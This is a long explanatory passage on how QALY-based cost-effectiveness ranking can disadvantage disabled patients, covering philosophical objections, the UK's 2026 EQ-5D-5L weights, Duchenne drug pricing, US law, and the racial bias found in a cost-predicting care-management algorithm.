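The philosopher Dan Brock (2009), in *Cost-Effectiveness and Disability Discrimination*, distinguishes six ways in which ranking by cost-effectiveness can put disabled patients below otherwise similar patients. *Disability and Health Care Rationing*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes scenarios with several causes. A disabled patient may have a lower quality of life after treatment, fewer years to live, or a smaller chance that the treatment works. Her disability may make treatment more expensive or reduce the improvement it brings. A patient who had no disability before treatment may also lose priority because she will have one afterwards.

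Take a treatment that costs £20,000 and gives a non-disabled patient 40 years in full health. Several quite different facts about a disabled patient can raise the cost per QALY by the same amount:

| How the disabled patient's case differs | Expected QALYs | Cost | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | 40 | £20,000 | £500 |
| Quality weight of 0.7 | 28 | £20,000 | £714 |
| 28 years of life, not 40 | 28 | £20,000 | £714 |
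| 70 per cent chance that treatment works | 28 | £20,000 | £714 |
| More expensive treatment | 40 | £28,570 | £714 |

A planner who saw only the last column could not tell these cases apart. Yet many people would accept a lower priority for a patient whom the treatment will probably not help, but object to a lower priority for one who will use a wheelchair and live just as long. Abolishing quality weights would correct only the row with the weight of 0.7 and leave the other three disadvantages in place.

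Brock assesses seven objections to ranking patients by QALYs and concludes that most of them capture part of what is wrong. One is that the ranking implies that disabled people's lives have less value. Another is that it puts disabled people in double jeopardy, or breaks the philosopher Frances Kamm's principle that, roughly, one misfortune should not make another more likely. Three more are that it conflicts with equality of opportunity, with giving everyone an equal chance to reach their full potential, and with priority for the worse off. A sixth is that it conflicts with the view that fairness requires planners to ignore some or most differences in what treatment achieves. The last is that equally effective treatments can receive different scores. An antibiotic that clears the same fatal infection in two patients has worked equally well in both, but it scores 40 QALYs in one and 28 in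 the other.

In 1995 Brock hoped that equality of opportunity would resolve the matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it did not, because a planner who wants everyone to have a fair opportunity still has to consider what each treatment costs and whether it will work, and disability can affect both. Brock later described the problem as "deep and unresolved".

### The QALY trap

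The obvious repair is to give a year of life the same value whether or not the person living it has a disability. To see what goes wrong, let q be the quality weight for the disability, and consider someone with 40 years ahead of her:

Value of saving her life without curing the disability = 40 × q

Value of curing the disability when her life is not in danger = 40 × (1 − q)

The two values always add up to 40. At a weight of 0.7 they are 28 and 12, and at 0.9 they are 36 and 4. Saving her counts as much as saving a non-disabled person only if the weight is 1, but then the cure is worth nothing. John and colleagues call this the QALY trap, after a remark by the physician Peter Ubel and colleagues that "the QALY model has us trapped". Oregon's 1993 ranking had this problem because it ignored quality of life.

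The difficulty does not depend on QALYs. Compare three things a doctor might do:

- A: save a person who will be in full health, as she was before.
- B: save a disabled person and cure the disability.
- C: save a disabled person and leave the disability.

Option A saves a person who is otherwise in full health, B saves a disabled person and cures the disability, and C saves a disabled person without curing it. Most people think B is better than C, because a cure is worth having. Many also think C is as good as A, because lives count equally. It follows that B is better than A, even though each ends with one person alive and in full health. To avoid that conclusion, someone has to deny that lives count equally, that the cure has value, or that "better than" carries over from one comparison to the next.

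Harris proposes saving lives first and using whatever resources are left to improve them. His rule requires counting life-saving treatments, and John and colleagues show how arbitrary the count can be. In their example, Ahmed needs seven procedures to live another 20 years, and Belin needs one that costs the same as Ahmed's seven together. If each procedure counts as saving a life, Ahmed has a much stronger claim than Belin for no good reason.

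Ubel and his co-authors proposed valuing life-saving and cures separately, with disability affecting only the value of cures. Suppose the health service will pay £100,000 to save a life and £30,000 to cure a disability. It would then pay £130,000 for two drugs that each do one of these, but only £100,000 for a single drug that does both, even though the patient ends up the same either way.

Kamm gives up the assumption about "better than". She proposes tossing a coin between A and B and ruling out C, but tossing a coin between A and C when only those two are available. John and colleagues imagine staff about to toss a coin between a healthy patient and an unhealthy one when a third patient arrives, whom they could both save and cure. Under Kamm's rule, they send the unhealthy patient away and toss the coin between the other two. If the healthy patient wins, the unhealthy one has lost his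 chance because of someone the staff did not treat.

### Priority for the worse off

John and colleagues' solution is moderate prioritarianism, which gives priority to people who are worse off over their lives as a whole. They apply it to Cecile and Roberto, who are both 40 and would each live another 40 years if treated. Cecile has always been in full health, while Roberto was born with a disease that gives him a quality weight of 0.5.

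| Patient treated | Cecile's lifetime QALYs | Roberto's lifetime QALYs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cecile | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Roberto | 40 | 40 | 80 |

A maximiser would treat Cecile. John and colleagues think a moderate prioritarian would probably treat Roberto, because the benefit goes to the person who has had less. If Roberto could gain only four more years, or 2 QALYs, the prioritarian would treat Cecile. Cures keep their value under moderate prioritarianism because any added benefit still counts.

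Whether Roberto wins depends on how much extra a benefit to the worse off counts, which John and colleagues do not specify. If a planner adds up the logarithms of people's lifetime totals, every doubling counts the same. Treatment would double Cecile's total from 40 to 80 and Roberto's from 20 to 40, so they tie. They would tie at any quality weight, since a lifelong disability reduces past and future years in the same proportion. If the planner adds up square roots instead, which gives the worse off less priority, Cecile wins because the sum is 13.4 if she is treated and 12.6 if Roberto is. The scheme can therefore rank patients with lifelong disabilities below, level with or above other patients, depending on how much priority the planner chooses to give the worse off.

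Giving priority to the worse off also doesn't help people who have only just become disabled. If Roberto had been in full health until the present illness and would live at 0.5 afterwards, he and Cecile would each have had 40 QALYs so far, and he could expect 20 more while she could expect 40. Cecile would be chosen however much priority the worse off received. The accident victim in Harris's original objection is in the same position as Roberto. John and colleagues accept this result, comparing it to saving someone who can recover fully from her injuries over someone who will go on suffering terribly.

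The scheme also has practical difficulties. A hospital would have to assess patients' past quality of life, which John and colleagues say is no harder than forecasting their future quality of life. Planners would have to decide who counts as worse off, including whether blindness is worse than deafness and whether poverty matters as well as health. Some people may find it insulting to get priority for being specially needy. John and colleagues reply that the scheme should compensate people only for conditions that those who live with them consider a disadvantage.

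### Four unpalatable consequences

Beckstead and Ord, in *Bubbles under the wallpaper*, argue that no rule for allocating treatment can avoid every unwelcome result. Their example concerns Alice and Beth, healthy 20-year-olds who have caught a disease that will soon kill them. The clinic can give only one of these treatments:

| | Option X | Option Y | Option Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 45 years, blind | Dies | Dies |
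| Beth | Dies | 60 years, blind | 35 years, full health |

After much thought, Beth strongly prefers Z to Y. Z also ranks above Y under the usual quality weight for blindness, 0.5, which gives Z 35 QALYs, Y 30 and X 22.5.

A clinic that chooses X over Y shows what Beckstead and Ord call a preference for smaller benefits, since Beth would gain 15 more years than Alice in the same condition. Choosing Y over Z is a pointless violation of autonomy, because it is worse for Beth and no better for Alice. Choosing Z over X is disability discrimination, because Beth would get fewer years than Alice and her only advantage is that she would be able to see. A clinic that avoids all three has cyclic preferences, with Y above X, Z above Y and X above Z. It would pay a little for each swap and end up with the option it started with and less money.

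One possible rule would give the right to treatment to whoever could gain the most years, and then let that person choose among the treatments. Suppose Beth qualifies because of option Y but chooses option Z. Just before the doctor injects her with Z, the vial for Y breaks. Beth no longer qualifies, so the doctor must treat Alice instead, even though nobody was going to use that vial. Lotteries have a similar problem.

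Beckstead and Ord think people are most likely to accept either disability discrimination or cyclic preferences. They do not endorse QALYs, but say their argument makes QALYs much more plausible than the alternatives. John and colleagues object that it is sometimes right to choose a smaller benefit for someone who is worse off. That objection does not apply to Alice and Beth, who have had equally good lives so far, so prioritarians would also choose Z.

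Davies, in *Bursting Bubbles?*, replies that a QALY system can produce the same cycle. Chris could live 60 years blind. Don could live either 55 years blind or 35 in full health and, unlike Beth, reasonably prefers the longer life. If a year of blindness counts as 0.5 QALYs, these options are worth 30, 27.5 and 35 QALYs. Don's 35 years therefore rank above Chris's treatment, which ranks above Don's 55 years. But respecting Don's wishes puts his 55 years above his 35, which completes the cycle. On this diagnosis, the conflict is between patients' preferences and any official measure of benefit, whether or not it takes account of disability.

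The two sides mean different things by autonomy. Beckstead and Ord call a violation of autonomy pointless when the patient and the experts agree that the outcome is worse. The experts disagree with Don, so on their view overruling him would not be pointless. Davies answers that if a patient's choice counts only when it matches the official score, it has no weight of its own, and the defender of QALYs has given up autonomy as well as non-discrimination.

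Davies's argument shows that QALYs have no special immunity, but it does not produce a workable rule. One option he considers is to compare only the treatments patients want, by the years of life each would give. Alice would then win with 45 years against Beth's 35, but Beth could save herself by claiming to prefer 60 years of blindness.

### Does disability make life worse?

Everything so far assumes that the disability lowers the patient's quality of life. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes (2009) disputes this in *Disability minority difference*, arguing that disability can make life harder without making it worse overall, much as belonging to a stigmatised minority can. If she is right, a weight of 0.7 for such a disability is a mistake, and the maximiser would not produce a larger benefit by treating the non-disabled patient in the opening example.

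The gap in Oregon's survey between disabled people's ratings and other people's is known as the disability paradox. Barnes's supporters can treat disabled people's ratings as first-hand knowledge. Brock argued that these ratings can mislead, because people who have adapted to a limitation may no longer notice its disadvantages. The disagreement is partly about what quality of life means. If it means how people feel about their lives, their own ratings are hard to overrule, but if it includes the range of things they can do, contented people can still lack something valuable.

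John and colleagues agree that standard weights are far too low for most disabilities, but they do not think Barnes's view removes the trap. Her view is more plausible for deafness than for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which gradually destroys movement and causes early death. Barnes accepts that becoming disabled can involve serious loss and disruption, so planners would still have to weigh preventing such losses against saving lives.

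A low QALY weight may also reflect how other people treat the disabled person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as unfair because stigma and bad policy make someone's life harder, and the health service then cites that hardship as a reason to give her less. A more accurate survey would not remove the unfairness, because the hardship it recorded would be real.

*Disability discrimination and patient sensitive health related quality of life* (2023) proposes redefining the quality being measured so that having a disability does not automatically mean being less than healthy. Treating an unrelated condition would then have comparable value for disabled and non-disabled patients. A wheelchair user with appendicitis, for example, would not lose QALYs because of the wheelchair. The paper does not present this as a complete solution. If planners want to value a treatment for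 the disability itself, they again need to give the disability a weight below 1, and they need a rule for when to use that weight.

Using each patient's own preferences as the weights would go further. Davies doubts that a health service could collect these preferences in a form that allowed comparison between people. Even if it could, higher ratings from disabled patients would also lower the priority of cures, as the Oregon ratings showed. John and colleagues welcome this lower priority when people with a condition such as deafness think it matters little.

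### Ranking by disability without naming it

Both sides agree that maximising QALYs can put disabled patients last for life-saving treatment, but they disagree about whether the smaller expected benefit justifies this. The quality weight already reflects disability, so a planner cannot answer Harris by pointing out that the formula has no separate term for it.

Harris saw that race and sex could affect QALY rankings in the same way. If a condition with a poor outlook mainly affects one ethnic group, or if women do better than men after an operation, a planner who ranks by cost per QALY will favour some groups over others without recording anyone's ethnicity or sex. Williams's principle that equal improvements have equal value does not prevent this, because the groups differ in how much they can improve.

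A lower rank does not by itself prove injustice. *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis and Disability Discrimination* concludes that most of the alleged discrimination is either not unjust or rests on a misunderstanding of the method. It identifies one case in which the method may disadvantage disabled people, but finds that the case does not fit any of the explanations it considers for why discrimination is wrong. Ignoring disability altogether would also be a mistake, since a disability sometimes means a treatment will not work.

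If a single quality weight determines both the value of saving a disabled person's life and the value of curing the disability, raising the weight increases the first value and lowers the second. Whoever sets the weight is therefore deciding how much priority to give each, even if they think they are only measuring health.

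## Who sets QALY weights, and what the evidence shows about disabled patients

In Britain, the general public sets the quality weights. Between January and September 2023, interviewers asked 1,200 adults how many years of life they would give up to avoid various kinds of ill health. Researchers turned the answers into a weight for every health state that a standard questionnaire can describe. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS in England on which treatments to fund, adopted those weights in August 2026.

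### From an interview to a weight

*How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026), from ISPOR, a professional society for health economists, describes the questionnaire, which is called the EQ-5D-5L. Patients rate themselves on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, from 1 (no problems) to 5 (extreme problems, or unable to do the activity). Their answers form a five-digit code. Someone coded 21143 has slight trouble walking, severe pain and moderate anxiety, but can wash, dress and work as usual. The value set gives each of the 5⁵ = 3,125 possible codes a quality weight by subtracting an amount from 1 for each problem.

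The weights come from a time trade-off. An interviewer asks the respondent to imagine living in a particular state of health for ten years and then dying. The interviewer then offers a shorter life in full health and varies its length until the respondent finds the two equally good. If she settles on seven years, she would give up three years in ten to avoid the state, and her weight for it is 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7.

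Some respondents would rather die at once than spend ten years in the state. The interviewer then adds ten years of full health before the ten bad years and asks again how many years of full health alone would be equally good. A respondent who says six would give up four healthy years to avoid the bad ones, so her weight for the state is (6 − 10) ÷ 10 = −0.4.

The EQ-5D-5L describes 3,125 health states, too many for one person to rate in one sitting. In *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, Rowen, Mukuria, Nathan and colleagues (2026) collected answers for 102 states and estimated the rest with a statistical model. Each participant rated ten states, and the researchers excluded any answers that participants said they would reconsider.

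The results depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions and model the answers. *Valuing health-related quality of life* reports an earlier survey of 996 people in England, which used the same questionnaire but combined time trade-offs with choices between pairs of states. The worst possible state scores −0.285 in the set from that survey and −0.567 in the 2026 set. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) scored each person's questionnaire with both sets. The average barely changed, but people who described their health as very bad scored 0.313 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the new one. NICE had refused to use the earlier set after a review raised concerns about its data and modelling, a judgment that some researchers still dispute.

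### The public or the patients

NICE (2026) requires quality weights to come from a representative sample of the UK population. The usual argument is that the public pays for the health service and should decide what it values. Asking the public also resembles asking people to choose an insurance policy before they know which illness they will get.

The public health researcher Dielle Lundberg, who is disabled, rejects the taxpayer argument in *Disability and Health State Utility Values*. Lundberg argues that researchers would not accept a survey of a majority group as evidence of a minority's experiences, yet most QALYs are based on people imagining impairments they do not have. A representative sample includes disabled people, but always as a minority, so their answers have little effect on the average. Lundberg adds that where buildings are inaccessible and discrimination is common, both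 disabled and non-disabled respondents may find it hard to believe that life with a disability can be good.

The strongest argument for using patients' ratings is that patients know more about living with their condition. Someone who has used a wheelchair for ten years knows things about it that a respondent on a video call does not. Brock's warning about people who have adapted is an argument against relying on their ratings. The gap between the two groups' ratings is also less consistent than campaigners often suggest. Lundberg notes that disabled people do not always rate their lives more highly than others expect, and that the difference varies with the population and the aspect of life.

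Patients' ratings can also lower the priority of cures, as they did in Oregon. Sweden has a value set based on the experience of people living in the health states being rated, and *Construct validity and responsiveness of EQ-5D-3L and EQ VAS in psoriatic arthritis* used it to check results calculated with the British public's weights. Calculating results with both sets at least shows when a decision depends on who did the rating.

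A different problem affects both groups, because a time trade-off asks people what they would want for themselves, while health services use the answers to choose between patients. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from OHE, a health economics institute in London, points out that people can want one thing for themselves and another for the health system. When researchers ask how the health system should treat people near the end of life, many respondents put better quality of life ahead of more time. The 2026 weights shift NICE's calculations towards more time.

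### What changed in Britain in 2026

The new weights replaced a set based on 1993 interviews, which used an older version of the questionnaire with three levels for each problem. *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) compared the two sets. The bottom row of the table below comes from Cheng and colleagues, who estimated how much lower people with a limiting long-term illness score than otherwise similar people.

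| | 1993 interviews | 2023 interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Average across all possible states | 0.137 | 0.322 |
| Median state | 0.109 | 0.336 |
| Worst state | −0.594 | −0.567 |
| Gap for limiting long-term illness | 0.294 | 0.255 |

The score for the worst state hardly changed, but most states of poor health now score higher and their scores are closer together. One reason is that the old set subtracted an extra 0.269 whenever someone had an extreme problem of any kind, which applied to 211 of its 243 states. The figures for long-term illness come from surveys in different years, 2014 and 2017, so some of that narrowing may be due to differences in who answered.

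The ranking of problems changed too. Pain is still the worst, but according to OHE, anxiety or depression and trouble with usual activities now count for relatively more, and trouble with mobility and self-care for relatively less. Some of the wording also changed. As OHE has noted elsewhere, the worst level of mobility used to read "Confined to bed" and now reads "Unable to walk about". That is a milder problem, so respondents with the same attitudes as in 1993 should deduct less for it. The new ranking therefore doesn't by itself show that the British have become less frightened of disability and more worried about mental health, though perhaps they have.

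When a new national value set raises the weight for the severe form of an illness more than the weight for the milder form, keeping patients alive in the severe form counts for more and moving them to the milder form counts for less. This tradeoff is the QALY trap. For example, if the weight rises from 0.4 to 0.55 for the severe form and from 0.7 to 0.75 for the milder one, a drug that keeps patients alive in the severe form gains 0.55 QALYs a year instead of 0.4, while a drug that moves them to the milder form gains 0.2 instead of 0.3.

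Biz and colleagues measured the effect by re-running 39 NICE decisions from 2016 to 2024 with the new weights:

| Type of medicine | Decisions | Average change in QALYs gained | Average change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | +12.5% | −11.1% |
| Other conditions, extends life | 11 | Mixed: up in 7, down in 4 | Mixed: down in 7, up in 4 |
| Other conditions, improves quality only | 11 | −37.5% | +61.4% |

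Every cancer medicine gained QALYs, while every medicine that only improved quality of life lost them. If a quality-of-life treatment that used to cost £20,000 per QALY lost the average share of its QALYs, it would cost about £32,000 per QALY, even though the drug and its price had not changed. Most of the trials had used the older questionnaire, so the researchers had to convert old scores into new ones, which makes the exact percentages uncertain. The direction of the change is hard to doubt, because it was the same in all 28 of those cases.

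The losing treatments were for migraine, ulcerative colitis, plaque psoriasis, atopic dermatitis, alopecia areata, sleep apnoea and three other conditions. NICE reviewed another 214 appraisals and found 29 more treatments that do not affect survival, for conditions including multiple sclerosis, Parkinson's disease and hearing loss. In its equality assessment, *Modular update* (2026), NICE accepted that the new weights were "likely to have a disproportionate adverse impact" on some disabled people, and it identified the risk as indirect discrimination.

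NICE went ahead, arguing that the new weights reflect what the public cares about now and come from better methods. It noted that some disabled people would gain, since British law treats cancer as a disability. To protect those who would lose, it promised to brief its committees on the problem and remind them of the discretion they already had, such as accepting evidence from other questionnaires. Whether this is enough will depend on how often committees use that discretion.

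NICE also multiplies QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7 for severe conditions. The new weights can lower this multiplier, because a patient whose illness scores higher appears to have lost less health. In a test on 57 decisions, the multiplier dropped from 1.7 to 1.2 in two, including one on a treatment for children with spinal muscular atrophy.

The change took effect on 27 August 2026 for new evaluations, and NICE will not reopen old decisions just to apply it. The drug industry's trade body ran its own check on 71 appraisals and concluded that patients could lose access to some medicines (Lamb, 2026, *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*). The companies it represents would lose sales if that happened, but its findings on which treatments gain and lose match those of Biz and colleagues.

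### Two bodies of evidence on disabled patients

None of this establishes whether disabled patients as a group do worse when planners use QALYs. *Do QALY-based CEAs discriminate against disabled patients?* (Ma, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) compared the QALYs gained by disabled and non-disabled patients in five scenarios where a treatment had different effects on quality of life or survival. Which group gained more depended on how much the treatment changed each group's quality and length of life, and neither group consistently gained fewer QALYs.

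They then searched a registry of published cost-effectiveness studies for matching cases in rheumatoid arthritis, type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease, and found 11 analyses. In nine, the disabled patients gained more QALYs, had a lower cost per QALY, or had a treatment that both worked better and saved money.

That is good evidence against the claim that QALYs always count against disabled people, but weaker evidence about how often they do, since 11 analyses of a few chronic diseases cannot represent all of medicine. The study also takes the published quality weights as given. If non-disabled people's fears had made a weight too low, a treatment that relieved the disability would look more valuable than it is, and this would count as an advantage for disabled patients in the comparison.

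Research on boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy suggests the opposite. *Discriminatory Properties of the Quality-Adjusted Life Year Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* (2024) compares five-year-olds who can still walk with 13-year-olds who no longer can, using a hypothetical drug that delays decline and death equally in both groups. At thresholds of $150,000 per QALY or more, the highest cost-effective price was 98 per cent lower for the boys who could not walk. At thresholds of $100,000 or less, the drug would not have been cost-effective for them even if it were free.

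*The Paradox of Life Extension with Traditional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (Sedita, Klimchak and colleagues, 2026) took the comparison further. Three of its five authors work for Sarepta Therapeutics, which sells drugs for Duchenne and benefits from any method that supports higher prices for them. However, they copied their model from the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), an American non-profit organisation that assesses whether drugs are worth their prices.

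ICER's quality weights for the disease fall from 0.73 in its early stage to 0.64 shortly before a boy stops walking, then to 0.21 once he has, and finally to 0.18. Most of the drop comes with the loss of walking, although boys at that point can usually still feed themselves, write, use a computer and go to school. The model calculates the highest acceptable price for a drug like this:

Maximum annual price = (QALYs gained × dollars per QALY − added care costs) ÷ years of treatment

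Sedita and colleagues tried three imaginary drugs, each of which pauses some part of the disease for ten years. These are the results for five-year-olds at $100,000 per QALY:

| What the drug delays | QALYs gained | Added care costs | Maximum annual price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline and death | 4.62 | $81,317 | $18,911 |
| Decline only | 3.38 | −$109,694 | $29,338 |
| Death only | 0.88 | $218,901 | −$6,506 |

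The formula gives the drug that delays only death a negative price, so an insurer following it would refuse the drug even if it were free. The drug that delays both decline and death is better for patients than the one that delays only decline, but the formula gives it a lower price because patients live longer and need expensive care during that time.

This last result arises partly because prices are quoted per year. At $200,000 per QALY, the better drug, which delays both, is worth about $843,000 in total, and the drug that delays only decline is worth about $786,000. The better drug still has a lower annual price because its value is spread over more years of treatment. At $100,000 per QALY, it is worth less in total as well, so the paradox remains but is narrower than the annual prices suggest.

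The negative price also results from the cost of care, not only from the low quality weight. Delaying death adds about 4.9 years of life, after discounting future years, and care costs roughly $45,000 a year. With a weight of 0.18 and $100,000 per QALY, a year of that life counts as $18,000. Any weight below about 0.45 would give a negative price. If the care costs are left out, as ICER and NICE both allow in a supplementary analysis, the price becomes positive. An insurer could therefore remove all prejudice from the weights and still find that a disabled person's survival costs more than it is willing to pay.

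### Why the findings are compatible

The two sets of findings fit the earlier example of Karen and Lisa, in which a low quality weight helped the paraplegic patient when treatment would improve her life but counted against her when treatment would only prolong it. Studies of these two kinds of treatment can therefore reach opposite results.

The trade-off between length and quality of life is only part of the explanation. The drug that delays decline without extending survival gains 3.38 QALYs for the five-year-olds, but 0.13 for the 13-year-olds who have stopped walking. The older boys gain so little because the drug holds them at 0.21 when they would otherwise have slipped to 0.18. That difference counts for almost nothing on the scale, though it may determine whether the boys can use their hands. Patients with a progressive disease can therefore lose out under QALYs even when a treatment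 affects only quality of life, if the scale already rates their quality of life very low.

An average over many studies is of limited use to a planner who wants to know whether a particular decision will disadvantage disabled people. The answer depends on whether the treatment lifts people out of a low-scoring state, holds them there or keeps them alive in it.

### Counting added years equally

ICER introduced another measure in 2018, the equal value of life years gained, or evLYG. It counts every year of life that a treatment adds at the average quality weight of the general population, whoever lives it. In the years patients would have lived anyway, it counts improvements in quality just as QALYs do:

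evLYG = QALYs gained in years the patient would have lived anyway + (0.851 × years of life added)

Sedita and colleagues used the population average of 0.851. Using it for the five-year-olds raises the benefit of delaying death from 0.88 to 4.15. At $100,000 per unit, the maximum price of the drug that delays only death rises from −$6,506 to $9,739 a year, and the drug that delays both decline and death overtakes the one that delays only decline. At $50,000 per unit, the drug that delays only death still has a slightly negative maximum price because of care costs.

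The new measure, the evLYG, has its own flaw because it gives every added year of life the same value, whatever its quality. Suppose two drugs each give a dying patient ten more years. One leaves her bedridden, with a quality weight of 0.3, and the other restores her to 0.9. The drugs produce 3 and 9 QALYs, but both produce 8.51 evLYGs. Anyone using the evLYG alone would see no reason to pay more for the second drug, although the patient would prefer it. Some disability advocates have said that the measure gives no value to improvements in quality of life. It does count improvements during the years patients would have lived anyway, but the criticism is close to the truth for the added years.

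Other proposals try to avoid both faults. Health Years in Total, which researchers at the University of Washington introduced in 2019, adds gains in length and quality of life instead of multiplying them, so a low quality weight cannot shrink the value of survival. Germany's efficiency frontier avoids quality weights by comparing a new drug only with existing drugs for the same condition. This works for setting prices, but a health service cannot use it to decide whether to spend its money on asthma or arthritis.

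### The American dispute and the law

The National Council on Disability, an independent federal agency that advises the President and Congress, called in 2019 for insurers to use alternatives to QALYs. It made its case again in *Alternatives to QALY-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analysis for Determining the Value of Prescription Drugs* (2022), arguing that QALYs undervalue drugs that extend disabled people's lives, that the weights do not reflect patients' experience, and that countries that rely on QALYs, including Britain, restrict access to treatment. The council also conceded that the alternatives could lead to discrimination if insurers used them carelessly.

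ICER responded to the 2019 report the day it came out. It agreed that nobody should use cost-effectiveness to discriminate against disabled people, but said that discarding quality-of-life measures meant rejecting patients' own experience. It accused the council of distorting how the method works and of assuming that any price a drug company sets must be fair. Disabled people often need more health care than others, so in ICER's view they suffer most when high prices lead insurers to restrict access.

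The council has the stronger argument on the narrow question of life extension, and ICER had partly conceded this by introducing the evLYG the year before. ICER's case is stronger on prices, because a buyer who cannot say how much good a drug does has little basis for negotiating, and the council's alternatives were mostly untested. The claim about patients' experience can support either side, since most quality weights record what the public imagines living with a condition is like.

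Congress has largely sided with the council. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars the health secretary from using QALYs or similar measures to decide what Medicare, the federal programme for older and disabled people, will cover or pay. The 2022 law that allowed Medicare to negotiate drug prices also bars using research in ways that treat extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as worth less. A 2023 bill would have extended the restrictions to other federal programmes, but it did not become law.

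The National Council on Disability pointed out in 2022 that this left large gaps. State Medicaid programmes could still consult QALY studies, and so could the companies that negotiate drug prices for private insurers. In 2024 the health department partly closed the Medicaid gap with a rule under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which forbids disability discrimination by anyone who receives federal money. The rule, which took effect that July, prohibited recipients from using any measure that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability" to deny disabled people a service or offer it on worse terms.

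The federal rule's wording covers the cases in which the evidence against QALYs is strongest, but still lets planners measure improvements in quality of life. An evLYG would probably be allowed, since it counts added years equally. Oregon's law of the same year is stricter because it bans general quality-of-life measures even when they would favour a disabled patient. The federal rule is also easier to undo than the statutes, since a later administration can rewrite it without Congress.

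## The US care-management algorithm that used cost to measure need

In the 2010s many American hospitals and insurers ranked patients by a score that forecast what each patient's care would cost. These scores had no quality weights for critics to find and object to, unlike QALYs, whose weights come from published surveys. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used of these scores and found that Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score, even though the cost forecasts were about equally accurate for both groups.

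### What the score was for

High-risk care management programmes offer people with complex illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated team of nurses and more primary care appointments. The help is expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose who gets it. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million Americans a year.

Ideally, a hospital would rank patients by how much the programme would help them, but this requires estimating how each patient would fare with and without it. Obermeyer and colleagues explain that health systems instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and developers build models to predict need. This assumption prioritises the sickest patients, who may have illnesses that no nurse can do much about. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) uses the term "omitted payoffs bias" for cases where a model's target leaves out something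 its users care about, which here is the programme's benefit to patients.

The researchers obtained the algorithm's scores for primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. All the patients had insurance, and 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. A score in the top 3 per cent qualified a patient for the programme automatically, and a score above the 55th percentile prompted the patient's doctor to consider enrolling them. The researchers also had the model's inputs, its target variable and the patients' later bills, diagnoses and laboratory results. Outsiders rarely get such access to a commercial algorithm and usually have to guess what it was built to predict.

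The inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, but not race. The obvious reason for leaving race out is legal, since lowering patients' scores for being Black would be direct discrimination.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

At the 97th percentile, where patients qualified automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings showed that, at any given score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Based on earlier medical research, the gap in blood sugar alone implied a 30 per cent difference in death rates.

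To estimate how this affected selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing white patients just above the cut-off with Black patients just below it who had more chronic conditions. They continued until the patients on either side of the cut-off were equally sick. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The figure of 46.5 per cent indicates how large the disparity was, but hospitals could not have expected a new model to produce it. The swaps relied on how many conditions patients turned out to have, which a hospital would not know in advance. The swaps also never gave a place to a sicker white patient below the line. When the researchers trained a new model to predict chronic conditions, 26.7 per cent of its top-scoring patients were Black.

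Black patients made up about 12 per cent of the sample and 17.7 per cent of those who qualified automatically, so they looked over-represented in a simple count. The disparity appears only in a comparison of equally sick patients.

### How accurate forecasts produced an unfair ranking

The model's target variable was a patient's total medical spending in the coming year. Its predictions held up about equally well for both groups:

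| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5 per cent of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58 per cent more chronic conditions than white patients, but their care cost only 12 per cent more. Among patients with the same number of conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. They had less surgery in hospital and saw fewer specialists, but they needed more emergency care and dialysis.

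Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons. Even people with insurance may struggle to reach a doctor if they lack transport or childcare, or cannot leave work. Many Black patients also have less trust in the health system, and some doctors treat them differently. In one trial, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors, and those who saw a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care.

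Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending a year for a white patient and $1,600 for a Black patient. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five will each cost $8,000 a year, and a model trained on past bills can correctly predict that amount for both. If the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000, a Black patient needs five conditions to qualify, while a white patient needs four.

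In symbols, let R be the score, C the cost that follows and H the patient's number of chronic conditions. E means "the average of", and the vertical bar means "among patients with". The study found roughly this:

E[C | R, Black] = E[C | R, white]

E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, white]

The first line is a standard fairness test, called calibration, applied to cost. A score can pass this test and still produce the result in the second line whenever one group receives less spending for the same illness.

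Giving such a model more inputs can make the ranking worse. In the invented example, a model given only the number of conditions would predict the same cost, somewhere between $8,000 and $10,000, for everyone with five conditions. That is too high for the Black patients and too low for the white patients. The cost predictions would be less accurate, but patients with equal needs would get equal scores. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) tested this idea on data that Obermeyer and colleagues released. It concludes that when developers can train a model only on a stand-in for need, such as cost, leaving out some inputs can improve both accuracy and equity in finding the patients with the greatest need.

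### Label choice

Machine-learning researchers also call the target variable the label, and Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the disparity to label choice. To test this, they trained three models on the same patients in the same way, again without race, and changed only the label. The table describes the 3 per cent of patients whom each model scored highest:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
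|---|---|---|---|---|
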